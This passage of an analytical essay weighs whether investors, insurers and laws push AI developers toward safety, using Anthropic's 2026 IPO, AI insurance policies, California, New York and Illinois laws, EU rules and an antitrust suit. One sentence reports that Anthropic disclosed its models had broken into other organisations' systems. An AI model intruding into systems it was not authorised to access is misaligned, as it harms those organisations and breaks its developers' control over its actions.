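Investors wanted the shares anyway. Anthropic enlarged the offering before the sale, as The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports, and sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion. The previous IPO record was SpaceX's $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price, on a day when the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026)).

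Strong demand at $83 shows only that buyers thought the shares were worth at least $83 after allowing for whatever risks they believed in. It does not show that they read a warning about human extinction and did not care. An investor might think that a share would be worth $108 if all went well, but that there was a 10% chance of a disaster that made it worthless. That investor would still pay about $97, close to the price at the end of the first day.

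The risk of human extinction should hardly affect the price of Anthropic shares. If everyone dies, an investor who bought them is no worse off than one who bought government bonds or kept the cash, so even a buyer who took the warning completely seriously would have no financial reason to ask for a discount. The price can reflect smaller disasters that ruin the company and leave the investor alive, but it is a poor guide to what people think about the largest ones.

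Amodei had spoken publicly about such risks for years, and the filing came out more than three weeks before the shares began trading, so the warnings were not news by then either. Some investors may also have bought because they thought Anthropic was more careful than its rivals. Others may have expected its reputation for caution to win business customers, without believing that the caution made its models safer.

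The first-day rise is even weaker evidence than the offer price. It is the difference between the market price and the price that Anthropic and its banks chose, and new shares often rise on their first day because banks set the offer price a little low.

A researcher measuring how much investors value safety would need two similar developers with different safety records, or one whose record suddenly changed. Matsumura and colleagues compared hundreds of companies in their study of carbon disclosure, but very few leading AI developers have publicly traded shares. Most of those that do, such as Alphabet and Meta, earn most of their money from other businesses.

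### Share prices after something goes wrong

An event study, the method researchers used to look for share-price reactions to pollution data, would get closer to an answer. But the best-known case in AI shows that the result can be hard to interpret. On 8 February 2023, after Reuters pointed out a factual error in an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard, Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% and the company lost about $100 billion in value. The Nasdaq Composite fell by a little under 2% that day, so about 6 percentage points of Alphabet's fall remain to be explained. Microsoft had launched a rival search chatbot the day before, so investors were probably more worried that Google was falling behind than that Bard might mislead people. If so, the fall put pressure on Google to move faster.

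Small effects on share prices would be very hard to detect from a single incident. If a company's shares typically move by about 2% a day for reasons unrelated to the market, news about an accident would have to move them by about 4% to stand out from chance. For a company worth $3 trillion, that is $120 billion, far more than the likely cost of most AI accidents so far. With 25 unrelated incidents, researchers could detect an average effect of about 0.8%. But listed developers have had few serious incidents, and news about one of them can move all AI shares at once.

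The most useful incidents for studying how investors react happened too early to affect a share price. Anthropic had no public share price when it disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. But people were already betting on the company's value in prediction markets, which Mowshowitz used to estimate that its value fell by about 4% after its third-quarter results in October. Researchers could look for a similar movement in July, if those markets had enough traders by then to produce a meaningful price.

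Now that Anthropic has a share price, investors' reaction to the next disclosure will be easier to study, though it may still be unclear which company deserves the blame. Anthropic's filing warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could affect its business, even if its own models did not cause it. If investors react to a rival's accident by selling shares in every AI company, a careful developer gains little in the market from having avoided one.

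A Morningstar analyst told investors to look for safety incidents, governance and monitoring in Anthropic's filing, but also to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow product releases or limit how the company makes money from its best models. A shareholder who follows that advice might welcome fewer accidents but still sell when the company delays a launch.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers have a more direct interest in prevention than shareholders do, because they pay when something goes wrong and gain little when a developer grows faster. After a surge in ransomware attacks around 2020, many cyber insurers began requiring customers to protect their accounts with a second form of identification. They could do this because they knew from thousands of claims which precaution would have prevented many of the losses.

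Insurers have few AI claims to learn from, and some have responded by excluding the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, began offering optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business liability policies. A company with such an exclusion must pay for its own AI accidents, which gives it some incentive to prevent them. But the exclusion does not reward careful companies over careless ones, since neither is covered.

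Other insurers have started to set conditions for coverage. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, ties its insurance for AI agents to its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes outside testing. This is close to what Moreira Tomei and colleagues had in mind. It could work well for common, measurable faults, such as an agent leaking a customer's data. The insurer would soon find out if its tests were too easy, because it would have to pay the claims.

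A company that already did the tests could get such a certificate without extra work, so the certificate does not show that the standard changed anything. Better evidence would be a list of the faults a developer had to fix before the insurer would cover it. There is little sign so far that any leading developer has changed how it trains or releases models in order to get insurance.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's filing warned that a catastrophe caused by AI might be too costly for any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" to cover. Insurers deal with such risks by limiting how much they will pay, which weakens their interest in preventing the disaster.

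Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and an insurance policy that pays at most $1 billion. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $1 million. A safeguard that halved the risk would prevent an average of $50 million of damage a year but save the insurer only $500,000, which is about the most the insurer could take off the premium. If the safeguard cost $10 million a year, the discount would cover at most about a twentieth of that.

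Having to pay for the damage above the limit would give the developer a stronger reason to buy the safeguard. But the developer can lose no more than it owns, and a court would first have to hold it responsible.

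## How much of the change is due to actual or expected law

Legislators in Europe and the United States were writing rules for AI companies while critics, graders and customers were putting pressure on those companies, so law is the main confounder. A company that publishes a safety framework after a bad grade may be reacting to the grade or to a bill that would soon require the framework.

A law can affect companies before anyone passes it. A company may publish how it manages AI risk to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. It may also publish to prepare for a law it expects, or to shape one, since legislators often copy what leading companies already do. Each motive should lead to different behavior. Companies that want to prevent a law should lose interest in publishing once the bill fails. Those that are preparing for one should publish shortly before the deadline and follow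 the law's wording. Those that hope to influence the rules should publish early and then support bills that resemble their own policies.

The leading companies' frameworks clearly influenced the rules. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced models, includes a finding that major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frameworks as a best practice, but that not all developers reported enough. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats this finding almost word for word. OpenAI and Anthropic later backed SB 315, an Illinois law that a technology trade group opposed, according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that lawmakers had amended it partly to meet Anthropic's concerns.

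A company's support for a law that requires only what it already does is weak evidence that it wants strict rules, because such a law puts little burden on the company and binds competitors that do less. It is also hard to separate the effects of law from those of voluntary disclosure when voluntary disclosure helped to produce the law.

### What the laws require companies to publish

| Law | Main duties apply from | What developers must publish | What they tell only officials or business customers |
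|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A safety framework; with each new model, summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Serious incidents, within 15 days; summaries of risks from in-house use |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | Serious incidents, within 72 hours; summaries of risks from in-house use |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 for frameworks and audits | Nearly the same as California, plus a redacted report of a yearly independent audit | Serious incidents, within 72 hours; unredacted audit findings stay with the company |
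| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 | A summary of the content used in training | Technical documentation |

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a final set of amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 and was the first state to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Some of the Illinois law's lesser duties, such as protecting whistleblowers, begin a year before the audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

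The full state duties apply only to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A smaller company that trains such a model has to publish only basic facts about it, such as the release date and intended uses. The rules do not cover models that needed less computing power, however capable they are.

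The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York and Illinois can fine a company up to $3 million for repeat violations. In all three states, only the attorney general can enforce these publishing duties in court, so customers cannot sue over them.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but its AI Office could enforce them only from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones (SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code (European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance (European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI*,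 2025), but observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, 2025). A company could therefore sign for purely legal reasons.

Much remains voluntary under the state laws. They require a developer to describe its danger thresholds, but not to set them at any particular level or to promise to stop if a model crosses one. A developer must report how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments, but can comply by truthfully reporting that none did. It can publish summaries instead of full results, and can redact trade secrets if it explains why. None of the four laws requires a company to tell the public how much computing power it used, or to publish its whistleblowing policy. In California's code, disclosure that matches or exceeds industry best practice is "encouraged,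 but not required" (California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*).

### Frameworks and legal deadlines

The first frameworks came too early for any of these deadlines to explain them:

| What companies published | Date | Nearest public promise or criticism | Nearest legal date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | September 2023 to May 2024 | White House pledges, July 2023 | EU duties, at least 14 months later |
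| Meta's framework and xAI's draft | February 2025 | Seoul deadline, the same month | EU duties, six months later |
| xAI's full framework | August 2025 | Months of criticism for lateness | EU duties, the same month |
| OpenAI's separate framework for legal compliance | May 2026 | None known | EU enforcement, three months later |

Expected law is harder to rule out as a cause than law in force. European legislators were already negotiating the AI Act in 2023, so developers could guess that rules were coming. California offers a partial test because its governor vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. If companies had been publishing mainly to head off that bill, they should have lost interest after the veto. Instead, the number of published frameworks more than doubled during 2025, and Meta and xAI both published something in the month of the Seoul commitments' deadline.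 Those commitments explain the timing better than any statute does, though the AI Act had passed by then and companies still had European rules to prepare for.

Law has much more influence on recent updates. The Future of Life Institute found that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Developers covered by SB 53 must now review their frameworks every year and publish any major change, with a justification, within 30 days. An update in 2026 is therefore poor evidence of public pressure, even if it follows a critical report. The content of an update can still be informative if it goes further than the law requires.

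### Companies that face different laws

Of the nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published frameworks, while Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not. The five with frameworks are all large American developers of the kind that SB 53 targets. If five of the nine companies were picked at random, the chance of picking these five would be 1 in 126.

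All five companies had published their frameworks before the governor signed California's SB 53, so the law cannot have caused the split, although the expectation of it may have contributed. The five are also all rich, face American journalists and compete for employees who care about safety. G42, an Emirati company that signed the Seoul commitments, published a framework too, which suggests that a company does not need to be based where the laws are to publish one.

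Mistral is the hardest case to explain by law alone. It is based in France, signed the EU's voluntary code and had promised a framework in Seoul, yet it came last in the index and had no framework. This is less surprising given that the index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the AI Office could enforce the rules against new models. Much of the documentation required by the AI Act also goes to officials and business customers, so Mistral could have written documents that the graders never saw. The case is stronger evidence that European law had not yet made companies open to the public than that Mistral was breaking the law.

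Meta refused to sign the code and said that Europe was "heading down the wrong" path on AI (Kroet, 2025). But it has a published framework, and its grade rose. Refusing to sign did not exempt Meta from the AI Act.

The transparency index allows a similar comparison with more companies. Seven of the 13 developers it graded in December 2025 had signed the whole code. They averaged 49 points, while the other six, including xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, averaged about 31. Part of the gap comes from IBM's record score of 95, without which the signatories' average falls to 42. Mistral also signed but scored only 18, so a signature is a poor guide to how open a company is. The gap may not be an effect of the code, since companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

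Exposure to state law is also hard to measure from outside. Nothing in SB 53 explicitly limits it to companies based in California (Crowell & Moring's *California’s Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers*), so it could apply to Alibaba, whose revenue is far above the law's threshold. Whether it does depends on how much computing power Alibaba used to train its models, and developers increasingly do not disclose such figures.

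### What companies publish beyond the legal minimum

Disclosures that no law requires are the best place to look for other influences. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic publishes both the specification of how its models should behave and its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses of its products that it has disrupted. None of the four laws requires these disclosures. The index gives credit for publishing specifications and system prompts, so it may have encouraged companies to publish them, but a company might also do so to attract programmers who want to know how a model will behave.

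In 2025, as risk management frameworks spread, OpenAI and Meta disclosed less about their computing power, which the law does not cover. If public grading were enough to increase disclosure, they should have disclosed more, since researchers had been grading disclosure of computing power for two years. But the same pattern could arise without any legal influence if disclosing computing power harms companies more than publishing a framework does.

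Expensive practices are rarer still. The institute's reviewers found that almost none of the nine companies had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that none had run an uplift trial on the flagship model the reviewers assessed. Such a trial measures how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help than without it. If outside reviews become common in 2027, it will be harder to tell why, because companies may be rehearsing for the audits that begin in Illinois in 2028, as Levi and colleagues advise them to consider doing. Those audits will check whether a developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls, not whether its models are safe.

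The laws could also be overturned. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). If a court struck down SB 53, researchers could see which reports companies continued to publish, which would be a better test of voluntary disclosure than any available now.

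### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

Voluntary guidance can affect a company's legal position. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes several ways American states have written voluntary standards into law. In Texas, a company accused of breaking the state's AI law can defend itself by showing that it followed the NIST framework or a similar one. Colorado's original AI act required businesses that use certain AI systems to have a risk management programme in line with NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, though a working group later proposed removing those references. California and New York require large developers to publish how they incorporate recognised standards, but do not require them to adopt any particular one.

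Courts can use the same guidance without a statute. To win a negligence case, an injured person must generally show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and judges often look to industry standards to decide what was reasonable. In product liability cases, they may use standards to judge whether a product was defective or its warnings adequate. Following a standard can also count in a company's favour when a court considers punitive damages, but Fryc cites cases where this was not enough, including one in which a manufacturer knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

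A company might therefore adopt the NIST framework because its lawyers want a legal defence, even if no customer or journalist has asked it to. A third of organisations told McKinsey that the framework had influenced them, but some of that influence may have come from legal concerns. Adoption for legal reasons could still have good results, but it would be wrong to count it as a success for market pressure.

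Public statements also carry legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims and has already brought cases against firms accused of misrepresenting what their AI could do (Mueller and Yoo 2025, *Taking Standards Seriously*). SB 53 goes further for large developers. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith, and lets the state fine a company that does not comply with its own framework.

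Legal penalties for false claims could make outside pressure more effective. A developer that exaggerated its safeguards to a grader used to risk little more than embarrassment, but a false claim could now lead to a fine and a public court case. Customers, investors and graders benefit if they can better trust what a company publishes.

But the same rule gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer breaks the law if it promises ten safeguards and provides nine, but not if it promises five and provides all five. Davis Polk describes the duty to follow published practices as an additional source of compliance risk. Frameworks will probably become shorter and more cautious, like the separate documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote for compliance.

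### Private standards or binding rules

Mueller and Yoo argue that voluntary standards, developed by industry with academics and civil society, are a better way to govern AI than traditional regulation, though they do not claim the standards are ideal. They say critics should compare the standards with regulation as it works in practice, where officials know less than engineers and rules are slow to change.

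Their main argument is that competition between standards lets users experiment and discover which works best. Many people once expected Bluetooth to become the usual way to connect devices to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it was faster and had a longer range. A government that had required Bluetooth would have locked everyone into the worse choice. Organisations that write standards also compete. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and other web developers grew tired of slow progress at one such body and founded another, which went on to standardise much of the web.

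Regulators could avoid choosing a technology by setting a target and letting companies decide how to meet it, as they do with air pollution. Mueller and Yoo doubt that this would work for AI because its risks are hard to measure. They propose that governments instead enforce the commitments companies make, correct market failures and prevent anticompetitive behaviour. They concede that industry may capture standard-writing and that nobody has to adopt the standards, but think that better-designed institutions can manage both problems.

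The difficulty of measuring risk also counts against their own proposal. Anyone could tell that Wi-Fi was faster than Bluetooth, but a business choosing between two AI developers cannot tell which one's safety standard is more likely to prevent a catastrophe, so competition may favour the cheaper standard. The people who chose Wi-Fi were also its users, while many victims of an AI disaster would have had no say in which standard the developer adopted. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had both weaknesses in its early years, and its members improved no faster than other companies.

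Supporters of binding rules also argue that voluntary reporting leaves out the companies that most need scrutiny. The California Legislature gave this as its reason for SB 53, and Barrett and colleagues had called for mandatory standards two years earlier. A law can compel disclosure from a developer that ignores scorecards and refuses surveys, if the state can enforce it.

SB 53 is closer to what Mueller and Yoo want than this dispute might suggest. Each company writes its own framework, refers to whatever standards it finds useful and can revise the document when technology changes, and the law specifies no tests or safeguards. Developers could decline the commitments that Han and colleagues modelled, but not break them. Under SB 53, a large developer has to write a framework, though it can write an undemanding one. Engineers are probably better than legislators at working out how to test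 a model, but they and their employers should not be the only people who decide how much risk everyone else has to accept.

### When law discourages restraint

Competition law may make it riskier for AI companies to slow down together. On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei published his essay on pacing AI development, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok. The subscribers claimed that public support for slowing AI development by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

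American antitrust law generally lets a company decide for itself to release fewer products or release them later, but restricts agreements between competitors to do so. Executives who each say in public that they favour a slowdown have not necessarily agreed to anything, and the filing of a lawsuit does not show that they have. But a statement such as "we will pause if our rivals pause" sounds more like an invitation to agree than a promise to pause alone does. Most of the leading developers' remaining commitments now have roughly that form. Companies already say they would lose too much to competitors if they stopped alone, and the lawsuit adds a legal risk to stopping together.

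Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Sam Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could distinguish sharing information about a dangerous flaw, which would be easier to defend, from agreeing on when to release products.

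Little evidence so far suggests that the suit has stopped companies from cooperating. By the end of September they were discussing whether to audit one another, and by mid-October Anthropic had signed the White House accord on outside scrutiny. The suit may have made executives more careful about what they say, which outsiders would find hard to detect. It cannot explain why four developers loosened their pledges to pause, because they had done so by July. A company's pledge to pause on its own also carries much less antitrust risk than a joint pledge.
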